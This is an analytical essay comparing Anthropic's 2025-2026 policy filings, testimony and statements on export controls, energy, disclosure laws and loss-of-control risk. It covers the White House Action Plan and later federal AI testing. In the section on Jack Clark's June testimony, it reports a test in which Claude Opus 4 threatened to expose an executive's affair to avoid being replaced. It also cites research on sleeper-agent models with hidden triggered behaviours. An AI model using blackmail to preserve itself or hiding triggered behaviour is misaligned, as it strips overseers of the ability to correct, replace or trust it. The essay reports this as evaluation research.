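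This argument about who holds power bears on catastrophic risk if an autocracy with a military advantage would use it to cause mass casualties, or would handle dangerous models more carelessly than a democracy. Amodei pointed to the Chinese government's human rights violations and its aggression abroad, which support the first possibility more than the second. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* disputed the choice he offered, reluctantly preferring an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one but adding that "those aren't really the only choices available to us."

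Anthropic could also have used misuse risk to argue for export controls. The danger that a more capable successor to DeepSeek's R1 would be free to download and would help with biological weapons is a reason to slow Chinese developers. Anthropic discussed R1 in the testing section of its March filing and chips in the next section, but never connected the two.

Only the fifth premise concerns loss-of-control risk. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the same month as the Diffusion Rule comment, Amodei described a race between the power of AI models and researchers' ability to understand them. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such autonomous systems worked. He argued that export controls could create a "security buffer" by giving democracies a clear lead as they approached powerful AI. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability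 before going further. He believed well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he thought, neither would dare to slow down.

On Amodei's more cautious estimate in that essay, a two-year buffer would probably not be enough. He thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the buffer would end by 2029. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The buffer could still help, because he thought every advance in interpretability improved the odds, even if the tools were imperfect, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

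The two essays also propose different uses for the lead. In January, Amodei suggested that AI might help to build better AI, so a temporary lead could become a lasting one, but only if the leader kept moving quickly. In April, he wanted the leader to use part of its advantage for safety, which would require slowing down. A country with a two-year lead could do some of each, but every month it waited would shorten the lead that the controls had created.

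Companies train the models, and Anthropic noted in its July report that the American ones compete with one another. If Anthropic paused for a year to study its model, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, and the United States would keep its lead over China without having used any of it for safety. The leading companies would have to pause together, under a binding rule or an agreement, for example. In the interpretability essay, Amodei proposed only that companies disclose their safety practices. Anthropic's 2023 proposal to halt models above a risk threshold might have served as such a rule, but the March filing leaves it out.

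### Abiri's critique

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against a related belief, that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he thinks it rests on: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that each country's sprint leaves every country more vulnerable, first to disinformation and cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. He takes this division into near, medium and long term from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

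Abiri mainly criticizes politicians and companies that use the race as a reason for deregulation, and he quotes OpenAI's and Google's March 2025 filings as examples. Anthropic did not ask for protection from AI safety rules. In July it asked for national-security exemptions from environmental review, but those would speed up construction without removing any safeguard on the models. His criticism of the second and third assumptions therefore mostly does not apply to Anthropic.

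Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread like other software, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, nobody will have the buffer of a year or two that Amodei hoped for. Amodei estimated in January that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, which is already a shorter lead than that.

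Anthropic's best answer is that China can copy a published method or a file of weights but not a million chips, and that the controls should matter more as training needs more chips. Amodei expected the gap in computing to widen greatly with the next generation of clusters. A small difference in benchmark scores is also a poor measure of how many months one country is behind another, particularly when the benchmarks are nearly saturated. Abiri's figures weaken the case for a lasting lead, but they come from a period when both sides could still train good models with tens of thousands of chips, so they do not settle whether a lead would last when training takes millions.

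His argument about the effect of the language is stronger. Anthropic closed its March filing with the hope that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". OpenAI and Google used similar appeals to competition to argue against regulation. An official who accepted Anthropic's account of the race could easily have concluded that regulation was a mistake, especially since Anthropic did not explain in the filing that the purpose of a lead might be to slow down.

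### More computing and a faster race

Export controls widen an American lead by slowing China, while new power plants widen it by speeding up the United States. If scaling laws hold, the new plants also bring forward the dangerous capabilities that Anthropic warned about in the same filing. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model power, in which a ban on chip exports to China gives researchers more time and a five-gigawatt cluster in Texas gives them less.

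Anthropic would reply that companies will build the clusters somewhere. It made a version of this argument in its April comment, writing that chips and grid components were so scarce that companies could not build the necessary infrastructure both in the United States and overseas in the near term. If chips limit the total amount of computing, more American power changes only where the computing happens, and the choice is between secure and insecure sites.

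That defence fails if electricity is the tighter limit, and in July Anthropic expected infrastructure to start significantly constraining American AI in 2028. In the March filing, Anthropic also said that a power shortage might lead developers to "postpone crucial R&D activities" until they had enough capacity, and listed this as a danger to American leadership. For someone worried mainly about loss of control, such a delay is close to what Amodei wanted export controls to make possible, but it would shrink the American lead if China did not also delay.

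Amodei seems to have thought of export controls, but not energy, as safety policy. His interpretability essay recommends research, disclosure rules and chip controls to improve the chances of understanding AI in time. It does not recommend building power plants, and neither did the list of safety advocates' policies he gave in June 2026, though he may have left them out for brevity.

### Whether an indifferent company would ask for the same

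A request in a filing is weak evidence that Anthropic was concerned about catastrophe if a company with the same business and no such concern would have made it too.

| Request | What Anthropic stood to gain | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Control the H20 | Slower Chinese competitors | Very little |
| Agreements with countries hosting over 50,000 chips | Slower Chinese competitors | Some freedom to rent computing abroad |
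| Lower the 1,700-chip limit | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Fund enforcement | Slower Chinese competitors | Nothing |
| Restrict exports of certain weights | Fewer freely available alternatives to Claude | Little, since it keeps its own weights secret |
| 50 gigawatts of new power | Cheaper and faster expansion | Nothing |

The power request clearly does not count as risk policy. OpenAI and Google also asked for faster permitting and a stronger grid, and Anthropic needed electricity as much as they did. The warning about stolen weights does not change this, because a model's weights are its developer's most valuable property and even a company indifferent to risk would want to protect them.

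The requests for chip export controls are harder to judge. Anthropic had a commercial motive for them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei said that DeepSeek might now belong among the big companies able to train frontier models. Slowing it down would help Anthropic. American developers were also short of chips, and any that Nvidia and its suppliers could not sell to China might have become available to them.

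But OpenAI had much the same interest in slowing DeepSeek and proposed looser chip controls. It wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but admit more countries to the top one, so that more of the world would adopt American AI. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Anthropic wanted the rule stricter in most respects, even though Amazon, one of its main investors, sells cloud computing around the world. It also fought publicly with Nvidia, the dominant supplier of the chips its industry depends on. A company that cared only about profit might have asked for the H20 ban without getting into the details of the 1,700-chip limit.

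Groups with nothing to sell wanted similar measures. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that the government steer the distribution of American chips to preserve the country's lead and make importing countries uphold its export controls. It also suggested technology to verify chips' locations, which might catch the smuggling that worried Anthropic while interfering less with honest buyers. Support from such groups shows that people can favour chip controls without a commercial motive, but it does not show that fear of catastrophe was the motive, because these groups also wanted to preserve the American lead.

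The four chip requests are therefore modest evidence that Anthropic cared about more than its sales, and they count as risk policy only with the premises Amodei added elsewhere. The energy requests could have counted more easily. In July Anthropic wanted developers to build on federal land, with federal agencies helping them get power and permits. It could have proposed that the government offer this help only to companies that let it test their models before release or met a standard for protecting weights, but it did not. Developers would have had a reason to accept such a condition, and the extra computing would have come with some of the safeguards Anthropic had asked for in 2023.

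## Whether the question and the audience shaped the text

Anthropic wrote its 2023 and March 2025 filings for different officials, who had asked different questions, and this must explain some of the gap between the texts. The wording of the two consultations helps in judging how much, but what Anthropic told other readers during 2025 is better evidence.

### What the two agencies asked

NTIA's April 2023 request contained 34 numbered questions about how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems were "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Several practically invited companies to propose rules for themselves. NTIA asked whether accountability could work "in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds", how measures, "whether voluntary or mandatory", should vary with a system's risk, and what a federal AI law should contain. It also asked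 whether some measures might hurt innovation and American developers' competitiveness.

Much of what Anthropic requested that year fits these prompts. Its central proposal was a risk threshold backed by compulsory testing, which NTIA had described in almost the same words. NTIA had also asked what the government should fund, and Anthropic suggested grants for interpretability research. A company that proposed no duties in response to these questions would have looked evasive.

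The dangers Anthropic named fit the prompts much less well. NTIA's examples of harm were discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, and threats to workers, marginalized communities and democracy. Its closest reference to loss of control was the phrase "emergent risks", at the end of its fourth question. Anthropic also raised models that deceive their testers, models that copy themselves, and the size of training runs, none of which is mentioned in any of the 34 questions.

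The 2025 notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, on 6 February. It has no numbered questions. OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and listed twenty sample topics, while allowing any others. The list begins with "hardware and chips, data centers, energy consumption and efficiency" and ends with "procurement, international collaboration, and export controls". The entries "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards" appear halfway down. Another entry, "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", is close to interpretability research. Other topics include open-source development, cybersecurity, privacy, defence, education and intellectual property.

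OSTP invited comment on risk and regulation, but it also made clear which answers it would dislike. In the notice's background section, it complained that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI by imposing burdensome government requirements". Any company that proposed mandatory testing or registration would have been asking officials to bring back the kind of rule they had just condemned.

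Anthropic had room to add a page on deception and autonomy. OSTP allowed 15 pages in 12-point type. A comment as long as the one from 2023 would have exceeded that limit, but Anthropic used only ten pages, while OpenAI used all 15. One could argue in Anthropic's defense that officials are more likely to read a short document, and that a request for the highest priorities discourages long lists.

The wording of the notice therefore explains well why the filing discusses chips, power and procurement, which were all on the list, and may explain its lack of firm duties. It does not explain why the filing gives loss-of-control risk only half a sentence, since the government had listed "risks" as a topic. Anthropic had written at length about deceptive models in 2023, when nobody had asked about them.

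Other companies' answers to the same notice also suggest that its wording left respondents room to choose what to say. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied within a week of one another, and only Anthropic named a duty that should follow if tests found a critical danger. But comparing the three filings cannot show what Anthropic would have written for a different reader.

### California, twelve days later

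On 18 March 2025, a group of academics and experts convened by Governor Newsom released a draft report on "workable guardrails" for AI (Governor of California, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025). Anthropic replied that week, less than two weeks after writing to the White House. It agreed with the group's emphasis on transparency, which it called "low-cost, high-impact", and argued that openness could increase consumer trust and encourage useful competition between companies.

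In this reply, Anthropic mentioned assessing its models for "misuse and autonomy risks". According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that tracks technology companies' blogs, the reply was 464 words long, and in it Anthropic also argued that governments could help improve transparency about safety and security practices. The White House filing is about nine times as long, but Anthropic never says in it that it tests its models for autonomy.

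The phrase described the company's own policy and was not a warning to California, so it should not be given too much weight. The dates matter more, because the company is unlikely to have lost interest in autonomous models on 6 March and regained it by the third week of the month.

### The moratorium and the blackmail test

That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed it in a guest essay for the *New York Times* on 5 June. Quartz quotes him calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warning that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he also described an internal evaluation of Anthropic's newest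 model, probably the experiment that his co-founder Jack Clark explained to Congress later that month.

Clark appeared on 25 June before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", gave him no more reason to discuss loss of control than the White House notice had. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025) still gave it about as much space as misuse. Clark called the two "accident risks" and "misuse risks", and described accidents as cases where AI systems do things their creators did not intend.

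His example was a test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that an executive would soon replace the model with a newer system, and that he was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to try to avoid being replaced. Clark told the committee that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested. He also said that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world.

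Clark then asked for federal capacity to test models for national-security risks and for "further afield risks like the blackmail example". In March, Anthropic had asked only for testing related to national security. Clark also turned accident risk into an argument about China, telling the committee that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". His first recommendation was stronger export controls. Anthropic thus raised loss of control in national-security terms in June, so its vocabulary in March does not explain why the subject was missing then.

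Timing explains part of the difference. Claude Opus 4 came out in May, so Anthropic could not have cited the blackmail result when it wrote to the White House in March. But Clark also cited Anthropic's 2024 paper on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden behaviour, to show that some risks are hard to test for. That paper was already available in March.

Clark did not ask for any new duties on developers. He reminded the committee that Anthropic's testing agreement with NIST was voluntary and that the company kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". He concluded from the sleeper-agent research that the country needed to be able to trust AI developers. The same finding could support a stricter conclusion, because if a test can miss a dangerous model, the public has more reason to want outsiders checking how companies build their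 models.

The committee may have been a more receptive audience than its name suggested. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army". Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about both the blackmail test and the sleeper agents. Clark's written statement covers these subjects independently of the members' questions, though he may have known they were interested.

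### The DeepSeek figures

Clark's statement also included the numbers missing from Anthropic's March claim about DeepSeek R1. Anthropic had asked an updated version of R1, released in May, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which experts had rated as concerning. The model refused four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so they answered about half.

The updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, compared with 17 for the original R1, about 50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 80 for Claude Sonnet 4. But Clark reported that the R1 models beat Anthropic's newest models on the hardest questions in a test about turning biological agents into weapons.

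These figures give a more balanced picture than the March filing. R1 was more likely than Claude to help, but much less capable in most of these tests. Clark did not publish the questions, arguing that national-security tests should stay secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. That is a fair reason to withhold the questions, but it would not have prevented Anthropic from giving the White House similar scores for the original R1.

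### Chhabra's testimony to the Senate

Anthropic's next appearance before Congress on China was quite different. On 2 December, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, its head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor the United States could control. He repeated the sentence from March that powerful AI would be built "during this Administration".

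In his account of the competition with China and his recommendations on chips and chipmaking equipment, Chhabra mentioned no equivalent of Clark's accident risks and did not call for any duty to test models or disclose results. The only responsibility he gave AI companies in these passages was to put national security first, and his example was Anthropic's decision to stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

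He also criticised the Biden administration for not taking action "decisive or rapid enough" to protect America's lead. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025) put those shortcomings in its headline. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had urged the Trump administration to keep the Diffusion Rule, one of Biden's last and broadest measures on AI. The two positions are compatible, since a good rule can come late, but Chhabra chose the one that a Republican chairman was more likely to welcome.

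Clark and Chhabra both addressed members of Congress who were worried about China, but only Clark brought up loss of control. The difference may come from the speakers' jobs, since Clark was head of policy, or from how narrowly each committee had defined its subject.

### Duties in the July proposal and SB 53

Anthropic made its most detailed request for new duties that year in July. In Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on 7 July, the company proposed rules that could apply at federal, state or international level. They would cover only the largest developers, and Anthropic suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Those developers would have to:

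- write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how they assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including weapons and "misaligned model autonomy";
- publish the framework, apart from sensitive details, and certify that they follow it;
- publish a system card summarising tests, results and safeguards when they release a model.

Because lying about compliance would break the law, existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that SB 1047's whistleblower provisions were too broad, and relying on existing protections was a narrower way to reach a similar result.

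The proposal goes well beyond the March filing and reverses its order of events. Developers would publish their tests first, partly to give policymakers the evidence to decide "if further regulation is warranted".

It still falls far short of 2023. Each developer would write its own framework and certify its own compliance, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would be obeying the law. The law would not require outside testing or let officials stop a model's release. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

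Anthropic took much the same view of SB 53, the California bill it endorsed on 8 September. The bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks, report on catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only inside the company. Developers that broke the rules could be fined. In the endorsement, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to mass casualties or substantial financial damage, and did not mention loss of control.

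The most revealing part of Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may be that it did not ask for outside audits to be restored. According to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, legislators had removed the audit requirement earlier that month. Anthropic suggested improvements in three other areas: the computing threshold, which might miss some powerful models; the amount of detail developers give about their tests; and regulators' power to update the rules. Two years earlier, mandatory outside testing had been one of Anthropic's main requests.

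Fear of the Trump administration cannot easily explain this, because the California Democrats who wrote the bill had proposed the audits. KQED reports a different explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He thought SB 53 could go further, but he had worried that the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would quickly become outdated in a fast-moving field. This agrees with what the company wrote to Newsom in 2024 and with the July proposal.

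The duties also placed little burden on Anthropic, which acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and its main competitors already followed. It argued that a law would stop rivals from dropping these practices under commercial pressure. In December Anthropic again asked for a federal version, saying that the law kept developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". In March, Anthropic's own White House commitments had disappeared from its website without an announcement.

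### Writing to the White House again

Anthropic later addressed the White House more bluntly, which is the strongest objection to the idea that it had softened its earlier text for that audience. When the Action Plan came out on 23 July, Anthropic welcomed much of it but said leading developers "should be held to basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for managing catastrophic risks. It added that it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". It also repeated its opposition to blocking state laws while there was no federal standard.

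Several things had changed since March. The plan was finished, so Anthropic no longer risked putting off its drafters. The administration had included research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems among its priorities, which Anthropic praised, so the subject was less risky to raise. The Senate had rejected the state-law moratorium 99 to 1. The July text was also a post on the company's website, where journalists, employees and customers would read it as well as officials. Any of these could have made the company bolder without a change in its beliefs.

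A sharper contrast came in October, when Clark published a speech called "technological optimism and appropriate fear". *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* (2025) recounts that he compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. In the usual story the light reveals harmless objects, but Clark said this time people would find "true creatures", meaning today's powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems and those to come. The company's support for regulation had already irritated White House officials. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporters that a major company's willingness to accept regulation "makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

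In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (21 October), Amodei (2025) responded to what he called inaccurate claims about the company. He agreed with Vice President Vance that policy should maximise good uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. He also listed the company's work for the government, including an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million, and its support for building more power plants. He did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic risk. He came closest when he said that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs", while explaining why models can seem politically biased.

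Amodei still defended the duties in SB 53 and said that he still wanted a federal standard. He noted that the bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had suggested an early version of the exemption. Under direct pressure from the White House, Anthropic kept supporting the rule that officials disliked but did not mention the danger that justified it. In March, by contrast, it had described the biological danger in some detail while asking for almost no rules.

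Clark's speech and Amodei's statement come closest to a controlled comparison, since two founders of one company published them in the same month. The comparison is still imperfect because Amodei was rebutting claims about startups, bias and party politics, and nobody had accused Anthropic of ignoring catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's second filing and the missing answer

One document might be more conclusive than any of these. In July, Anthropic praised the Action Plan's proposal for another RFI, on federal regulations that hold back AI, as closely aligned with its own priorities. OSTP opened that consultation in the autumn, and OpenAI replied on 27 October, again through Lehane (2025), by then its chief global affairs officer.

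Lehane put electricity first. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. Safety appears in the fourth and last part, where he used a question about burdensome rules to ask for easier testing. He pointed out that export controls can require companies to get licences before their staff do safety work related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so he asked for a general authorisation. He also wanted legal immunity for responsible companies that test whether their models endanger children, if they use approved and tightly contained methods.

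Lehane repeated OpenAI's March offer of voluntary testing in return for protection from state safety laws. He also wanted more staff and technical resources for CAISI, annual reports on its evaluations, and published comparisons of foreign AI systems. He asked that any future federal rules expire unless the government renewed them. He proposed no safety duty for developers and did not mention loss of control.

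OpenAI's October filing shows that a company can write about dangerous capabilities even when the question is about removing regulations. It also suggests that the word "safety" had become less awkward by then. In March, OpenAI had almost avoided the phrase "AI safety", but in October one of Lehane's headings called for removing obstacles to "safety testing".

We found no response from Anthropic to this consultation and no comment from it on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. Either may exist, and its absence here is not evidence of the company's views.

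### Changed beliefs, changed priorities or a different reader

The table sets Anthropic's statements beside one another. All dates are in 2025.

| Date | Main audience | Models acting against their developers' intentions | Duty requested for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | White House, answering the RFI | Half a sentence on control of agentic models | Testing, if there is evidence of critical risks |
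| Mid-March | California's working group | "Autonomy risks", in a description of company policy | Support for a government role in transparency |
| 5 June | *New York Times* readers | An internal model test, probably the blackmail one | Federal transparency standard |
| 25 June | House committee on China | "Accident risks", with the blackmail test | None |
| 7 July | Governments at any level | "Misaligned model autonomy" | Publish safety frameworks and system cards; tell the truth about compliance |
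| 23 July | White House, after the Action Plan | Not named, but praise for research on control | Publicly verifiable standards for catastrophic risks |
| 8 September | California, on SB 53 | Not named | Publish frameworks and reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| 21 October | White House critics | Not named | SB 53 and a federal standard |
| 2 December | Senate subcommittee | Not named in the passages on competition and chips | None in those passages |

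Little in the record suggests that Anthropic stopped believing in loss-of-control risk. The company mentioned autonomy to California within two weeks of the March filing, and Amodei's April essay on interpretability was largely about systems that people do not understand. Clark's testimony and the July proposal followed. In June 2026 Amodei listed loss of control among the main risks that governments needed to address.

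Anthropic's priorities on regulation had changed, and the change was much the same for every audience. Every duty it requested in the second half of 2025 was about disclosure or honesty. Its texts for Washington, California and the general public did not ask for registration of training runs, compulsory outside testing or a power to halt releases. Anthropic had already dropped these requests from its main proposals by October 2024, so it seems to have set them aside, at least for the time being. By June 2026 Amodei thought "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so quickly. Anthropic (2026) then proposed duties that went further, but only for developers of large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

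The audience's influence is clearest in what Anthropic wrote about disclosure. It called for a legal requirement in October 2024, only encouragement in March 2025, and a legal requirement again by July. Anthropic probably asked the White House for less than it wanted in March because it expected a firmer request to fail, though it could have changed its mind twice in nine months. The same explanation fits loss-of-control risk, which Anthropic discussed before and after the March filing but barely mentioned in it.

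Other causes may have contributed. The moratorium gave Anthropic a new reason in June to offer a federal alternative to state laws, and the blackmail test gave it a vivid example. Neither can explain why the March filing was weaker than the previous October's essay. Clark's testimony shows that the company did not always avoid the subject with Republicans, so "fitted to its reader" must mean something narrower than fitted to the reader's party. Anthropic said least about loss of control when it was trying to influence a White House document that officials had not yet written, and when it was defending itself against the same White House.

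Anthropic's March filing to the White House leaves out the worry it raised with California, but nothing in it contradicts the California text. Still, an official who read only the March filing would hardly have known of the worry. If Anthropic answered the autumn consultation, that response would be the best check on this reading, because it would have gone to the same office seven months later. If it asked for mandatory disclosure, that would suggest that timing shaped the March filing more than audience did.

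## What the national-security wording achieved

Defenders of the March 2025 filing say its security language kept risk policy under consideration in an administration that distrusted talk of safety. Critics say Anthropic gave up the substance to get a hearing. Later events can test both claims only imperfectly, because nobody can know what a bolder filing would have achieved in 2025.

### What the Action Plan adopted

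The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. The plan contains over 100 directives to federal agencies, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). In the plan's introduction, officials promised to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

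Several of the directives closely resemble Anthropic's requests. The White House wanted the government to evaluate the national-security risks of frontier models, and it told the intelligence agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also asked the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on jobs using existing data, a more modest step than adding the new survey questions Anthropic had suggested.

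Outside experts on AI law liked the testing provisions. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, was "particularly excited" that the administration had recognised that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* said the evaluations were unlikely to bring new rules at first, since CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that worrying results could prompt other regulators to act. Anthropic had proposed roughly the same order in March, with evidence first and duties perhaps later.

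One section of the White House plan called for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the White House cited the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national-security work. Anthropic's March filing had not asked for such research, so it cannot have been the source of this proposal.

Defenders of the national-security wording can say that officials who disliked the word "safety" would still fund safety research described as a security need. Critics can answer that Anthropic could therefore have raised loss-of-control risk in March, in the same security language, without being ignored.

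The plan did not require developers to make disclosures. In its July response, Anthropic called transparency standards and strict export controls "crucial next steps", a firmer position on disclosure than it had taken in March. It also tried to show that safeguards impose little burden, pointing out that it had switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without slowing its own progress.

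The White House was also unsympathetic to Anthropic's request for export restrictions on certain model weights. It praised models that anyone can download and wrote that the decision to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer".

National-security arguments should have worked best on chips. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer. Anthropic objected to the reversal, quoting the plan's statement that denying advanced computing to adversaries was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". The argument failed, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing it to approve such sales case by case.

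### The requests and their results

The table follows the filing's main requests. The second column shows whether OpenAI, Google or others asked for something similar in March 2025.

| Request in March 2025 | Similar requests | Result by the end of 2025 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute | OpenAI, in a new form; advocacy groups | Kept, renamed CAISI and given new tasks | Tests models under voluntary agreements with more developers |
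| Government testing for national-security risks | OpenAI, Google, Frontier Model Forum | In the Action Plan; voluntary | June 2026 order adds classified cyber tests; still voluntary |
| Compulsory testing if there is evidence of critical risks | Neither OpenAI nor Google | Not adopted | Not adopted; Anthropic now wants it without the condition |
| Tighten the Diffusion Rule | OpenAI wanted it looser; Google objected to its burden | Commerce Department declined to enforce it and planned to rescind it | Not among the priorities on Anthropic's policy page |
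| Block H20 sales to China | Neither OpenAI nor Google | Restricted in April, allowed again that summer; H200 sales announced in December | Case-by-case licences for the H200 under the January 2026 rule; Anthropic still wants strict controls |
| Stronger laboratory security | OpenAI and Google, in part | CAISI told to help developers protect themselves | Anthropic wants a legal duty |
| More power and faster permits | OpenAI, Google | In the Action Plan, with an order to speed up data centres | Anthropic still wants new permitting rules and more power lines |
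| Faster federal purchasing of AI | OpenAI, in part | In the Action Plan, but agencies must buy "neutral" models | Pentagon barred Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Encourage a common standard of disclosure | Neither OpenAI nor Google | No federal standard; California made disclosure compulsory | New York also has a law; Anthropic has drafted a federal one |

The AI Safety Institute is the best example for defenders of the national-security wording. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing. He also told it to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its testing work continued under a new name that omitted the word "safety".

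In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements for the renamed body to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive called the arrangement the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI.

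Anthropic fared worse in federal purchasing than the policy it had recommended. The Pentagon wanted a contract that would allow "all lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attributes the refusal to concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration then sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Platformer reported in May that one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to expand agencies' access to them.

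### Why adoption does not show influence

Anthropic got at least part of what it asked for on all five requests that OpenAI or Google fully or partly shared: the institute, government testing, laboratory security, power and purchasing. Its other four requests, on compulsory testing, the Diffusion Rule, the H20 and disclosure, had all failed at the federal level by the end of 2025, although the H20 restriction lasted a few months.

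One would expect this if the White House had mostly chosen proposals it already favoured. Its request for information had listed energy and procurement among the sample topics before companies replied. The testing provision was even older. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that it matches one in the National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Anthropic recommended some of the memorandum's directives in its March filing.

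Many other respondents made the same security argument for testing, so if this language saved the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic shares the credit with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told the White House that AI with advanced biological and cyber capabilities could severely harm national security, and that the institute had the technical skills to keep officials informed (ARI 2025). The Frontier Model Forum made a similar argument on the same day.

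A weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic's unshared requests were also the most expensive for others, particularly Nvidia, so their failure doesn't prove that Anthropic had no influence on cheaper ones. Officials may have taken useful detail from its proposals on testing or confidential computing. But they have not explained which submissions shaped the plan, and when Anthropic says that many recommendations "reflect" its filing, it is claiming only a resemblance.

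### Mythos and the June 2026 order

The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. The model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer reported that the White House opposed, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to search for flaws in Microsoft products.

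The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Mythos triggered the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical, so the lobbying may have changed the order less than BGR implied.

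The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. One clause bars using these provisions to require licences or pre-release government clearance.

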